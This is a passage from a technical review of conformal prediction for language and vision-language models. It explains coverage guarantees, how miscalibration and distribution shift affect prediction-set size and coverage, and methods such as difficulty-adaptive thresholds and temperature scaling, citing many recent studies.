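No experiment in the paper tests whether miscalibration lowers average coverage. Wang and colleagues measure how often sets miss the right answer, but only for sets built from samples. In their one comparison with logits, on MMLU with two Llama models, they report set size. In their appendix, they describe split conformal prediction as a way to make any rough measure of uncertainty, from any model, statistically rigorous. Their proof that TRON works uses the same argument about ranks that establishes coverage for sets built from logits.

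### The rank argument

Each of nine calibration questions and one new question has a nonconformity score for its true answer. The new question's true answer is unknown, so we can't compute its score yet. But if the ten questions are exchangeable, that score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, from smallest to largest.

With a permitted error of 20%, the threshold is the eighth smallest of the nine calibration scores. The right answer is in the set whenever the new score is at or below this threshold. That happens if the new score is among the eight smallest of all ten, which has a probability of 8/10.

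For $n$ calibration questions, with the threshold in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, the same reasoning gives

$$P(s_{\text{new}} \le s_{(k)}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Tied scores can only raise this probability. The argument holds whatever the scores mean, as long as the software computes them in the same way for old and new questions and nobody has used the calibration answers to tune the model or the score.

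Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case of scores that are random noise. With four options and a 90% target, each option would have about a 90% chance of entering the set, so the sets would hold an average of 3.6 options. They would be useless, but they would still contain the right answer 90% of the time.

The coverage guarantee also holds for an overconfident model. Suppose a model gives the four options of every question probabilities of 0.95, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005, but its top option is right only 70% of the time, its second 22%, its third 5% and its fourth 3%. If 100 calibration questions follow these rates exactly, 70 true answers have a LAC score of 0.05 and the next 22 have a score of 0.97. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 91st smallest score, which is 0.97, so every set contains the top two options and coverage is 92%. The second option is included despite its 3% probability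 because it was the true answer to 22 of the 100 calibration questions.

Coverage also held in tests on real models. In *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025) built LAC sets from the token probabilities of 16 vision-language models on six multiple-choice datasets, using half of each dataset for calibration and aiming for 90% coverage. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only 32.4% of the questions correctly, but its sets contained the correct answer for 90.7% of them. Coverage was 90.9% for InternVL3-8B, which answered 56.8% correctly. Every model's average coverage over the six datasets was between 89.2% and 91.8%.

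The lowest coverage for any model on any dataset was 85.5%, for Molmo-7B on a set of visual maths problems. With a dataset of this size, chance usually moves coverage only one or two points from the target. This result is further off, but one such result among 96 is not very surprising.

### What the average covers

The coverage guarantee holds on average over both questions and calibration sets, but anyone who deploys a model has only one calibration set, which determines the coverage on future questions.

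Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this coverage. Across calibration sets, and provided there are no ties, it follows

$$\text{Beta}(n + 1 - l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

The half-brackets in the second formula mean rounding down. The table shows the results for a 90% target.

| Calibration questions | Average coverage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points |
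| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 90.0% | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points |

With 50 calibration questions, the sets have about a one in nine chance of covering less than 85% of future questions. The formula depends only on $n$ and $\alpha$, so a badly calibrated model is no more likely to fall short in this way than a well-calibrated one.

Published results can hide the variation. Kumar and colleagues averaged coverage over 100 random splits of the data, with as few as 50 calibration questions for some subjects. The averages were close to 90% for every subject, as the theory predicts, but coverage on individual splits could easily have been several points off.

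### Sets that trust the model's own numbers

The guarantee comes from the calibration questions, so a set built without them does not have it. The overconfident model from earlier puts 95% on its top option but gets only 70 of 100 answers right. If we add options until their probabilities sum to at least 90%, we stop after the first one, so the set contains only the model's answer and coverage is 70%. An underconfident model would produce larger sets than it needs.

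Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, measured the shortfall on estimation problems such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer is given as an exponent of ten, in this case 13. They asked small commercial models for an interval that should contain the answer with a given probability. For GPT-4o mini, they also built sets from token probabilities, adding whole numbers from the most probable down until their combined probability passed the target. The table shows how often the intervals and sets contained the right answer.

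| Target | Interval stated by GPT-4o mini | Set from its token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The token probabilities did much better, but at the 99% level their sets still missed ten times as often as they should have. The stated intervals had nearly the same coverage whatever confidence level was requested. Epstein and colleagues suggest that each reply may draw on only part of the range of answers that the model's information supports. The interval then leaves out unlikely values outside that part, however high the requested confidence.

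Epstein and colleagues corrected the stated intervals with split conformal prediction. The nonconformity score was the distance by which the true answer fell outside the interval, and the threshold was the amount by which to extend the interval at each end. Coverage of the 99% intervals, which had averaged 65% across models, rose to about 99%. They state that miscalibration does not affect this guarantee, although better intervals need a smaller correction.

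Newer and larger models have the same problem. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to estimate 400 population statistics with 95% intervals, such as the percentage of people in Germany who are extremely conscientious. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 only 9.5%. More reasoning did not consistently help.

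After conformal correction, coverage was close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset. The method divides the error of each estimate by the width of its stated interval. If the threshold on this ratio is $\hat q$, the estimate is $\hat y$ and the stated interval has width $w$, the corrected interval is

$$[\hat y - \hat q\, w,\;\; \hat y + \hat q\, w]$$

Hobor and colleagues found that $\hat q$ was typically between 2 and 5. The formula extends the new interval $\hat q$ original widths on each side of the estimate, so the new intervals are 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals, not two to five times as the paper says. An estimate of 25% with an interval of 20% to 30% gets a new interval of 5% to 45% when $\hat q = 2$, and 0% to 75% when $\hat q = 5$.

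Part of that width comes from the small number of calibration questions, at most 30 per combination. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so one very bad estimate can widen every interval. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 calibration questions, but guaranteeing 95% coverage with finite intervals requires at least 19.

### When the questions change after calibration

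If new questions differ systematically from the calibration questions, exchangeability fails, and miscalibration can then lower average coverage even in conformal sets. Suppose a model always puts 95% on its top option, and the threshold is set using biology questions, where that option is right 95% of the time. On law questions, it is right only 70% of the time. For a target of 90%, the threshold includes only the top option, so coverage on law is 70%. If the model had been equally overconfident on biology, calibration would have set a lower threshold that included more options.

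In experiments by Du and colleagues, noise lowered accuracy but not confidence, so a threshold computed on clear images would probably lose coverage on noisy ones.

Good calibration on both kinds of question wouldn't fully solve the problem for LAC. A threshold computed on easy questions can exclude most of the options on hard ones, where every probability is low. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, LLaMA-13B's token probabilities were fairly well calibrated, with an ECE between 1% and 7% depending on the subject. But the model lost coverage when a threshold computed on computer science questions was used for business ethics. The losses were smaller between related subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

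Azad and colleagues tried the same with images, computing APS thresholds on one dataset and using them on another. Coverage averaged 92.8%, compared with 93.5% when the calibration and test data came from the same dataset, and they took this as a sign of robustness. However, some of the APS sets were already larger than necessary, with coverage of 98% and 99% on two datasets of science questions, so they could lose some coverage and still meet the target. Coverage was 83% in the worst transfers, which went from a hard benchmark with up to ten options to two others with fewer options.

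Far larger coverage losses have occurred in medicine, though the clearest examples don't involve language models. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict kidney disease from patient records. Four of the five met a 90% coverage target on patients from the original dataset, but coverage was between 21% and 25% for all five on records from a different hospital database.

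The same study attributes the fifth model's failure on the original data, where coverage was 80.3%, to miscalibrated probabilities. The rank argument rules this out if the calibration and test patients were exchangeable. Chance is a more likely cause, because the published coverage rates are consistent with a test group of only 61 patients. If the calibration group was of similar size, a ten-point shortfall would be unusual but not extraordinary.

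Even a change in how common each answer is can break the coverage guarantee. In a test described in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), researchers resampled the original images to change the mix of diagnoses, and the guarantee held on the original mix but not on the new one. Averaging coverage across hospitals can hide such failures, because high coverage at one hospital can offset low coverage at another (*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, 2026).

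Language models add a further complication because their probabilities depend on everything in the prompt. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), a model saw answers from other AI agents before giving its own. When those agents all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%, even though the question hadn't changed. The threshold had been calibrated on conversations without this pressure. Calibrating on conversations with the same kind and amount of pressure would restore the guarantee, but this requires knowing in advance how often such pressure occurs.

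The coverage guarantee can also fail for more mundane reasons. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) warns about calibrating on benchmarks of hand-picked difficult questions, and about users who choose their questions after seeing the calibration set. Updating the model also requires a new threshold.

If only the mix of questions has changed, one remedy is to give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. In principle, the weight of a question $x$ is

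$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)}$$

which is how much more common such questions are in use than in calibration. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates these weights from numerical representations of the prompts' meaning. On MMLU, the method came closer to the coverage target than ordinary conformal prediction when the subject changed. It needs no answers to the new questions, but it relies on good estimates of the weights. It also can't help if the model has become less accurate on the very same questions.

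### What local labels can buy

The more dependable remedy is to collect new calibration questions from the setting where the model will be used. For prediction sets, the table of standard deviations shows how many questions are needed, however poor the model's confidence estimates are.

A hospital may want to accept single answers without review and still limit the errors among them, which is more demanding. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) studied how many local labels this takes, using five open vision-language models and three sets of medical image questions. The system accepts an answer if the model's confidence in it is above a threshold. At least 95% of the time, the chosen threshold must keep the error rate among accepted answers to 20% or less. They call the share of accepted answers "coverage", which is different from the coverage of a prediction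 set.

They compared using all the labels to choose the threshold with using half of them to retrain a probe that estimates from the model's activations whether an answer is right. The probe was originally trained on everyday photographs. The table shows the share of answers that the system could accept across all five models.

| Dataset | Local labels | All labels for the threshold | Half for retraining the probe |
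|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 1,000 | 6.8% | 37.6% |
| PATH-VQA | 2,500 | 0% | 11.4% |

The system couldn't accept any answers under a guarantee covering all five models together when it had 250 labels or fewer. The same was true at an error limit of 10%, whatever the number of labels. At 5%, even guarantees for individual models weren't possible.

Prediction sets avoid this outcome because they can grow until they include the right answer often enough. A system that gives single answers has to find a group of them that is reliable enough, and there may be none. Average accuracy on PATH-VQA was only 39.5%.

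Results for individual models were often better, and retraining didn't always help. With 500 labels on SLAKE, the system could accept 48.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers when it used all the labels to set the threshold, but only 5.1% when it used half of them for retraining. The original probe already ranked this model's answers well, so the labels were more useful for proving that a threshold was safe.

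Low calibration error did not mean that the system could accept many answers. On SLAKE, one of the probes had an ECE of 0.031 before any retraining, but the system could accept just 7.6% of answers with it. With simple scores based on token probabilities, it could accept 11.5%. How many it can accept depends on whether the most confident answers are nearly all right, whereas ECE averages over all answers.

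Two simpler ways of choosing a confidence threshold often exceeded the 20% error limit. Accepting every answer with at least 80% confidence, which requires no labels, exceeded it in 12 of the 28 cases where any answers were accepted. Choosing the threshold that just met the limit on the labelled questions, with no margin for chance, exceeded the limit on new questions in 409 of 778 cases. The thresholds with a guarantee exceeded it in 1 of 210 cases.

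The guarantee also depends on what counts as a new case. SLAKE has more than 11 questions per image, and the split put questions about the same image in both halves, so the figures above apply to new questions about familiar images. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated each image as one case and used 1,000 labels, 30.6% of answers were accepted with retraining and none without it. If the scanner, the mix of patients or the style of question changes, the guarantee no longer applies, and the hospital has to collect new labels.

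## How does miscalibration change the size of the sets and where they fail?

The labelled calibration questions keep average coverage on target even when a model is badly miscalibrated, but they can't keep the sets small. If a model is overconfident by the same rule on every question, its sets are the same as they would be with accurate probabilities. But if it is as confident in its mistakes as in its right answers, its sets may have to include almost every option.

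### Why rescaling leaves the sets alone

In the planet example, nine calibration questions gave a LAC threshold of 0.60, and the set held Jupiter, with a score of 0.50, and Saturn, with 0.58. Squaring every score doesn't change their order, because they all lie between 0 and 1. The eighth smallest score therefore still belongs to the same calibration question, and the threshold becomes 0.36. Jupiter now scores 0.25, Saturn 0.34 and Neptune 0.90, so the set is still Jupiter and Saturn.

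The same holds for any strictly increasing function $g$. Sorting the transformed scores gives the same order, so the new threshold is $g(\hat q)$, and

$$s(x,y) \le \hat q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g(s(x,y)) \le g(\hat q)$$

The function has to be the same for every question and every option. Temperature scaling fails this condition when there are more than two options, because it rescales each question's probabilities separately to make them sum to one. The function must also be applied to the finished score. Inflating the probabilities before adding them up into APS scores can change the order of those scores, and therefore the sets.

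### What confident errors do

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a collection of four-option questions correctly. The target is 90% coverage, the score is LAC, and the calibration sample is large enough that sampling error is negligible.

When model A is right, it gives its top option a probability of 0.70 and the others 0.10 each. When it is wrong, it gives the options 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15, and the true answer is its second choice. The true answer therefore has a LAC score of 0.30 on 80% of the questions and 0.70 on the other 20%. Covering 90% requires a threshold of 0.70, which includes every option with a probability of at least 0.30. The prediction sets therefore contain one option when the model is right and two when it is wrong, for an average of 1.2.

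Model B always gives 0.97 to one option and 0.01 to each of the other three. The true answer scores 0.03 on 80% of the questions and 0.99 on the rest, so the threshold has to be 0.99. Every option then passes, so every set contains all four answers.

Suppose B instead assigns 0.80 to its top option and 0.067 to each of the other three. If its mistakes are spread evenly over those three, B is now perfectly calibrated. The threshold drops to 0.933, and every option still passes.

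| Model | ECE | AUROC | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 1 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B with calibrated probabilities | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |

The worst-calibrated model has by far the smallest prediction sets. Model A's confidence is 30 points too low when its answer is right and 40 points too high when its answer is wrong, but it is always higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Model B's confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so no rescaling can separate them.

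AUROC depends only on the top answer, whereas sets also depend on how the model ranks the others. Suppose A still gave its top answer 0.40 when wrong, but gave each alternative 0.20. Its sets would need all four options on those questions, and the average size would rise to 1.6. If instead B kept its constant 0.97 but always ranked the true answer second when it was wrong, two options per question would be enough. A model's sets are therefore smaller if its confidence is lower when it is wrong, and also if it ranks the true answer high on those questions.

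Confident errors enlarge the sets most when they are more frequent than the permitted error rate. With a 90% target, the sets may miss the correct answer on 10% of the questions. If model B were right 92% of the time, the threshold could meet that target without covering any of its mistakes. Every set would hold one answer and coverage would be 92%, but each miss would be a single wrong answer given with 97% confidence. At 80% accuracy, the threshold must be loose enough to include the correct answer on some of the questions the model gets wrong, which fills the sets with extra options even on easy questions.

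In tests by Huang and colleagues, base models gave wrong answers with at least 95% confidence on 0.2% to 0.5% of all questions, and instruction-tuned models did so on 2.5% to 9.3%. In three of the five tuned models, these errors would use up the whole 5% error allowance of a 95% coverage target. The comparison is loose, because the answers were free text and confidence was an averaged token probability. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, also ranked wrong answers above right ones less reliably in the tuned models, with an AUROC of 0.51 compared with 0.78 in the base models.

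*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) gives more direct evidence that better ordering shrinks sets. It describes a score trained to keep sets small. In 17 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, this score produced significantly smaller sets than the model's logits at similar coverage, most clearly on questions with many options. In another six, the sets shrank but coverage also fell.

### Scores with few distinct values

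Model B's sets cover 100% of the questions, above the 90% target, because its unlikely options all have the same score and any threshold must include all of them or none.

Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, give a bound that shows how far ties can push coverage above the target. For ordinary split conformal prediction with $n$ calibration questions, it comes to

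$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \text{coverage} \;\le\; 1-\alpha + \mathbb{E}[m]$$

where $m$ is the largest share of the $n+1$ true answers that have the same score. Without ties, $m$ is $1/(n+1)$ and coverage can barely exceed the target. If half the scores are equal, a 90% target allows anything up to 100%.

Stated confidence can easily produce that many ties. In the film-review test by Merdjanovska and colleagues, Qwen3-32B stated exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Answer frequency also takes few values when it is computed from a few samples. Token probabilities can tie too, because some are recorded as exactly 1, as *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* notes.

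Software can break ties at random. If each of B's three unlikely options is included half the time, coverage is exactly 90% and the average set holds 2.5 options instead of 4. Doing the same for A shrinks its average set from 1.2 options to 1.1. However, the same question may then get a different set next time. Ranking the tied options by a second signal would be better, if one is available.

### The 2024 benchmark

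In 2024, Ye and colleagues published the best-known measurements of set size in language models. They tested nine families of open models on five tasks with 10,000 questions each: exam questions from MMLU, reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning, choosing a reply in a dialogue, and choosing a summary of a document. They used half of each dataset for calibration, set a 90% target, and averaged the results over LAC and APS and over three prompts. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never the right answer.

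Among the models with 6 to 14 billion parameters, the average set size ranged from 2.17 options for Qwen-14B to 3.75 for Falcon-7B. Qwen-14B was right 74.0% of the time and Falcon-7B 24.8%. Ruling out everything except the four real options and scoring those at random would give an average of 3.6 options per set, so Falcon-7B's sets gave a user no information about which of the four was correct.

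Ye and colleagues stress that a more accurate model can have larger prediction sets, and give four examples. In an appendix, they also report set sizes without the two extra options. The table shows both results, with the more accurate model first in each pair.

| Task | Models | Accuracy | Set size, six options | Set size, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Qwen-7B, Llama-2-7B | 55.2%, 45.6% | 3.26, 3.20 | 2.78, 3.45 |
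| Commonsense | Qwen-14B, Yi-6B | 91.0%, 76.5% | 2.02, 1.88 | 1.54, 1.77 |
| Dialogue | InternLM-7B, MPT-7B | 43.7%, 24.4% | 3.63, 3.59 | 3.13, 3.75 |
| Summaries | InternLM-7B, Falcon-7B | 34.4%, 24.7% | 4.47, 3.92 | 3.69, 3.77 |

With only the four real options, the more accurate model has the smaller sets in all four cases. The six-option results therefore reflect how much probability a model gives to "I don't know" more than how well it separates the real options.

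Averaging LAC and APS also hides a large difference between them. On the commonsense task, Qwen-14B's LAC sets held 1.01 options on average and covered 91.4% of the questions, while its APS sets held 3.03 and covered 99.2%. With 5,000 test questions, chance can't explain why APS coverage was nine points above the target. Tied scores could explain it, and so could a version of APS that also includes the option that takes the total probability past the threshold.

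### Does instruction tuning enlarge the sets?

Ye and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, testing the tuned versions both in the chat format and with the base models' plain prompt. Tuning enlarged the sets of all three Llama-2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) under both prompts, and more in the chat format. With the plain prompt, the two smaller Llama-2 models produced larger sets even though tuning made them more accurate. Falcon's accuracy and set size also both rose. The Yi models became less accurate, and their sets grew. DeepSeek was a partial exception, since tuning raised accuracy under both prompts and its largest model's sets did not grow with the plain prompt.

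A model that answers more questions correctly but needs larger sets must be ranking its candidates worse somewhere, and confident errors are an obvious possible cause. But these comparisons also used six options, so a tuned model may instead give more probability to "I don't know", which would enlarge its sets without any increase in confident errors.

Ye and colleagues gave an ECE only for InternLM-7B and did not report calibration for the base and tuned pairs. Huang and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later measured how post-training changes calibration on newer models, but did not report set sizes. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports an ECE of 14% to 20% for preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions. It attributes this to preference collapse, a tendency to favour certain responses excessively, which carries over to the option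 letters. Such a model would resemble model B, so it is plausible that post-training worsens calibration and that this enlarges the sets. Nobody seems to have measured both effects on the same models.

### Set sizes in newer models

The newer benchmarks mostly compare different models, not base and tuned versions of the same model, so they test the other findings better. In the study of vision-language models by Azad and colleagues, the average LAC set over six datasets ranged from 3.2 options for InternVL3-8B, the most accurate model, to 4.7 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the least accurate. Within every family, the larger model had smaller sets. Ye and colleagues had found exceptions. For example, Qwen-72B had larger sets than Qwen-14B on reading comprehension, even after they removed the extra options.

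Models with nearly the same accuracy can still produce sets that differ by a whole option. On WorldMedQA-V, a set of clinical questions with images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right 63.8% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 63.1%, but their LAC sets held 3.8 and 2.8 options on average. GPT-4o Mini and Gemma 3 27B were both right about 58% of the time, with sets of 3.1 and 3.8 options. These differences arise because one model, when it is wrong, ranks the true answer higher or is less confident in its mistake.

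Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (*Knowing When to Abstain*, 2026) followed the 2024 procedure on two collections of medical exam questions, with open models and several from OpenAI. More accurate models again had smaller prediction sets. Adding an option to abstain usually enlarged the sets far more than deleting key details from the question did, though GPT-4.1 was among the exceptions. Part of the increase occurs simply because there is one more option to include. This supports the suspicion that the two extra options distorted the 2024 results.

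Even a fairly capable model needs large sets at higher coverage targets. In *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needed an average of about 2.6 of MMLU's four options for 95% coverage. Methods with similar average set sizes can still differ in how often they return a single answer. With a regularised version of APS, 78% of the sets had more than one option. A method designed to return single answers where possible cut that to 54%, while the average size rose only from 2.60 to 2.63.

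### Easy questions covered too often, hard ones too rarely

The first section described a model that gives every answer 80% confidence and gets all its arithmetic questions right but only 60% of its history questions. With equal numbers of each, its ECE is zero. Suppose we use it to build LAC sets with a 75% coverage target. The threshold admits only the top option, so coverage is 100% in arithmetic and 60% in history. Average coverage is 80%, above the target, and neither it nor the ECE reveals the low coverage in history.

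Real models show milder versions of this pattern. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), prediction sets from OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, contained the correct answer for 90.1% of clinical questions overall, but coverage fell below the target on infectious diseases and on questions about definitions. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a general reasoning model, had smaller sets, covered 93.8%, and was more consistent across specialties.

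Without strong assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every single question and still return small sets. If every individual question is extremely rare, the calibration sample almost certainly doesn't contain the one being tested. Changing which of that question's four options is correct, and nothing else, would then leave the sample the same, so the method would return the same set. Since the guarantee has to hold whichever option is correct, the set must include each option at least 90% of the time. The average set must therefore hold at least $4 \times 0.9 = 3.6$ options, as many as with random scores.

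The solution is to assume that similar questions behave similarly, or to aim only for coverage within groups. Min and colleagues divide the remaining error into three parts, which arise because the score is only an estimate, the calibration sample is finite, and the threshold is based on questions that differ from the one being answered. A larger calibration sample reduces the second part, but it doesn't reduce the third if all questions share one threshold.

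### Thresholds that change with the question

Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, let the threshold depend on how difficult a question appears. A language model samples several answers, a second model scores each one, and the set contains the answers that score below the threshold. A question counts as covered if at least one answer in its set is right.

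For GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems, they measured difficulty by the average score $T$ of the first five answers, where a higher score means a worse answer. The threshold is a curve,

$$\beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 T^2$$

The threshold was fitted by quantile regression. With a 90% target, this method penalises a threshold that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The fit also includes the new question with a trial score, which turns an ordinary regression into a conformal method with a coverage guarantee.

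The table compares one common threshold with two versions of the method. The shortened version keeps the answers in each set in the order they were sampled and drops any that come after the best-scoring one. The cautious version keeps the full set and aims for coverage slightly above the target. "Worst group" is the lowest coverage in any group.

| Test | Target | Worst group: common threshold | Shortened version | Cautious version |
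|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 90% | 57.4% | 88.7% | 89.1% |
| TriviaQA | 70% | 49.3% | 62.8% | 69.2% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 79.9% | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Flickr8k (image captions) | 97% | 85.2% | 93.2% | 95.2% |

On the simulated data, which involved no shortening, the first version reduced average set size from 16.7 to 15.5 out of 50 candidates. A curve fitted without the conformal step reached 84.3% in the worst group, so most of the gain came from adapting the threshold to difficulty, and the conformal step added a few percentage points.

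On real data from GSM8K, average set size fell from 4.73 to 2.35 with the shortened version but only to 4.59 with the cautious one, so the shortening explains most of the drop. Returning only the best-scoring answer to each GSM8K problem, which makes every set size one, gave 96.4% coverage overall and 86.5% in the worst group. On TriviaQA with an 80% target, the shortened sets covered only 76.2%, since the proof applies to the full sets. The cautious version reached 80.1% and raised coverage in the worst group from 65.1% to 76.3%, but its sets grew from 1.43 to 1.72 answers.

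The GSM8K result also shows a limit of such a guarantee, which ensures the target coverage on average under any nonnegative weighting of the questions that the features can express. A weighting that counts only the hardest fifth of the problems is not a quadratic curve in $T$, so the guarantee does not apply to that fifth, where coverage stayed more than six points below the target. On TriviaQA, the features defined the same two groups that the test used, and the cautious version came within a point of its 70% target. With simpler features, its worst-group coverage was only 53% to 57%.

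Ye, Pan and Li prove that an ideal threshold that varies with difficulty can also give smaller sets than a common one, under certain conditions on the scores. This is consistent with the theorem of Sadinle and colleagues that a common threshold gives the smallest average set, because that theorem assumes true probabilities. A score from a second model may not mean the same thing on an easy problem as on a hard one. In multiple choice, if varying the threshold makes the average set smaller at the same coverage, the scores can't have been true probabilities.

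### Evening out coverage by topic

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) studied differences between topics in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*. They had models write texts about people, cities, films and five other kinds of subject. They then split each text into claims and removed those with the highest uncertainty scores. Coverage here is the share of texts whose remaining claims are all true, and the target was 80%.

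The method rescales the uncertainty scores for each prompt instead of varying the threshold. A small neural network predicts a suitable threshold $\hat\tau(x)$ from a numerical representation of the prompt. The method divides all the prompt's uncertainty scores by $\hat\tau(x)$, then calibrates one common threshold for the rescaled scores on separate data.

The divisor varies by prompt, so it changes the order of scores across prompts but not within each one. Dividing every score by the same number would leave the prediction sets unchanged. Average coverage holds even if the network predicts badly, because scores for old and new prompts are divided in the same way, but coverage by topic does depend on good predictions.

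| Model | Range over topics, before | After | Average distance from 80%, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% to 85.6% | 79.0% to 81.5% | 3.60 points | 0.87 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.1% to 87.7% | 77.7% to 81.4% | 6.45 points | 0.85 points |

Gemma's weakest topic was artworks, where the original filter kept too many claims, and its most over-covered topic was films. The adjusted filter removed more claims about artworks and fewer about films, and kept about as many overall. But both filters removed more than 80% of all claims on average. Coverage also varied more between random splits of the data with the adjusted filter. For artworks, the standard deviation rose from 4.3 to 5.8 points.

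Using a separate threshold for each topic came even closer to the target, with average distances of 0.33 and 0.50 points, but it requires knowing every prompt's topic. On multiple-choice questions from 16 MMLU subjects, a common threshold covered the correct answer too often in professional medicine and too rarely in clinical knowledge, and the adjusted scores brought both closer to the target. Kumar and colleagues had avoided this problem by calibrating each subject separately.

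Similar coverage across types of content is of little use if a method discards almost every claim. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) reports tests on medical answers in which one baseline came within one percentage point of the 80% coverage target for all three types of content but kept only 6% of the claims. Another baseline kept 56% overall, but its coverage ranged from 76% to 85% across the types. The paper's own method, which sets a threshold for each group, kept 71% overall, with coverage between 79% and 80%.

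Small groups have a further drawback, because each threshold is based on fewer labels. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured this drawback for systems that either give a single answer or abstain. When the mix of question types changed after calibration, a common threshold led to errors above the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for each combination of subject and difficulty eliminated these failures for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. Difficulty mattered most, since grouping by subject alone left failures in about 11% of trials. On the harder MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B abstained on every question.

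## Does recalibrating the model first give better prediction sets?

Some researchers correct a model's probabilities before building prediction sets, expecting more accurate confidence to give better sets. Most tests of this have used image classifiers. In those tests, correcting overconfidence hardly changed LAC sets. It made APS sets larger but their coverage more even across classes. Methods that fit the score for small sets rather than accurate confidence do produce smaller sets, but some need much more access to the model.

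### How temperature scaling reorders scores

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, which corrects overconfidence, and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. The order of the options within a question stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Researchers usually choose the $T$ that minimises cross-entropy or ECE on labelled questions. The formula is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ (taking its square root when $T = 2$) and rescaling the results to sum to one.

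With two options, a probability $p$ becomes

$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

This is an increasing function of $p$, and it is the same for every question, so LAC sets stay exactly as they were.

With three or more options, the result also depends on how the other options share the remaining probability. Suppose the score of the true answer to a calibration question sets the LAC threshold. An option of a new question then needs at least that answer's probability to enter the set.

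| | Original probabilities | At $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration question | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.52, 0.42, 0.07 |
| New question | 0.64, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.49, 0.26, 0.26 |

Before scaling, the new question's first option enters the set because its probability, 0.64, is above the threshold of 0.60. After scaling, its probability is 0.49 and the threshold is 0.52, so the set is empty (if the same calibration question still sets the threshold). This scaling flattens the distribution, moving probability from the top option to the alternatives. The new question has two strong alternatives and the calibration question has only one, so the new question's top option loses more probability.

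### The image classifiers

Dabah and Tirer fitted temperatures for six image classifiers and built prediction sets with a 90% coverage target. All six were overconfident, so every fitted temperature was above 1. The table shows three of the classifiers before and after temperature scaling. The gap is the distance between a class's coverage and the target, in percentage points, averaged over the 5% of classes where it was largest.

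| Images and classifier | LAC size | APS size | LAC gap | APS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels), ResNet50 | 0.91 to 0.91 | 1.04 to 1.13 | 11.1 to 11.2 | 5.0 to 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels), ResNet50 | 1.62 to 1.57 | 5.31 to 9.14 | 13.9 to 12.9 | 12.6 to 9.0 |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels), ResNet152 | 1.95 to 1.92 | 6.34 to 11.1 | 23.1 to 23.9 | 16.0 to 13.8 |

Average coverage stayed within 0.1 points of the target throughout. On CIFAR-100, APS sets grew for about a third of the images, stayed the same size for about half, and shrank slightly for the rest, so the overall increase in size did not come from a few extreme images. On CIFAR-10, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time, so its top label alone was usually enough to reach 90% coverage.

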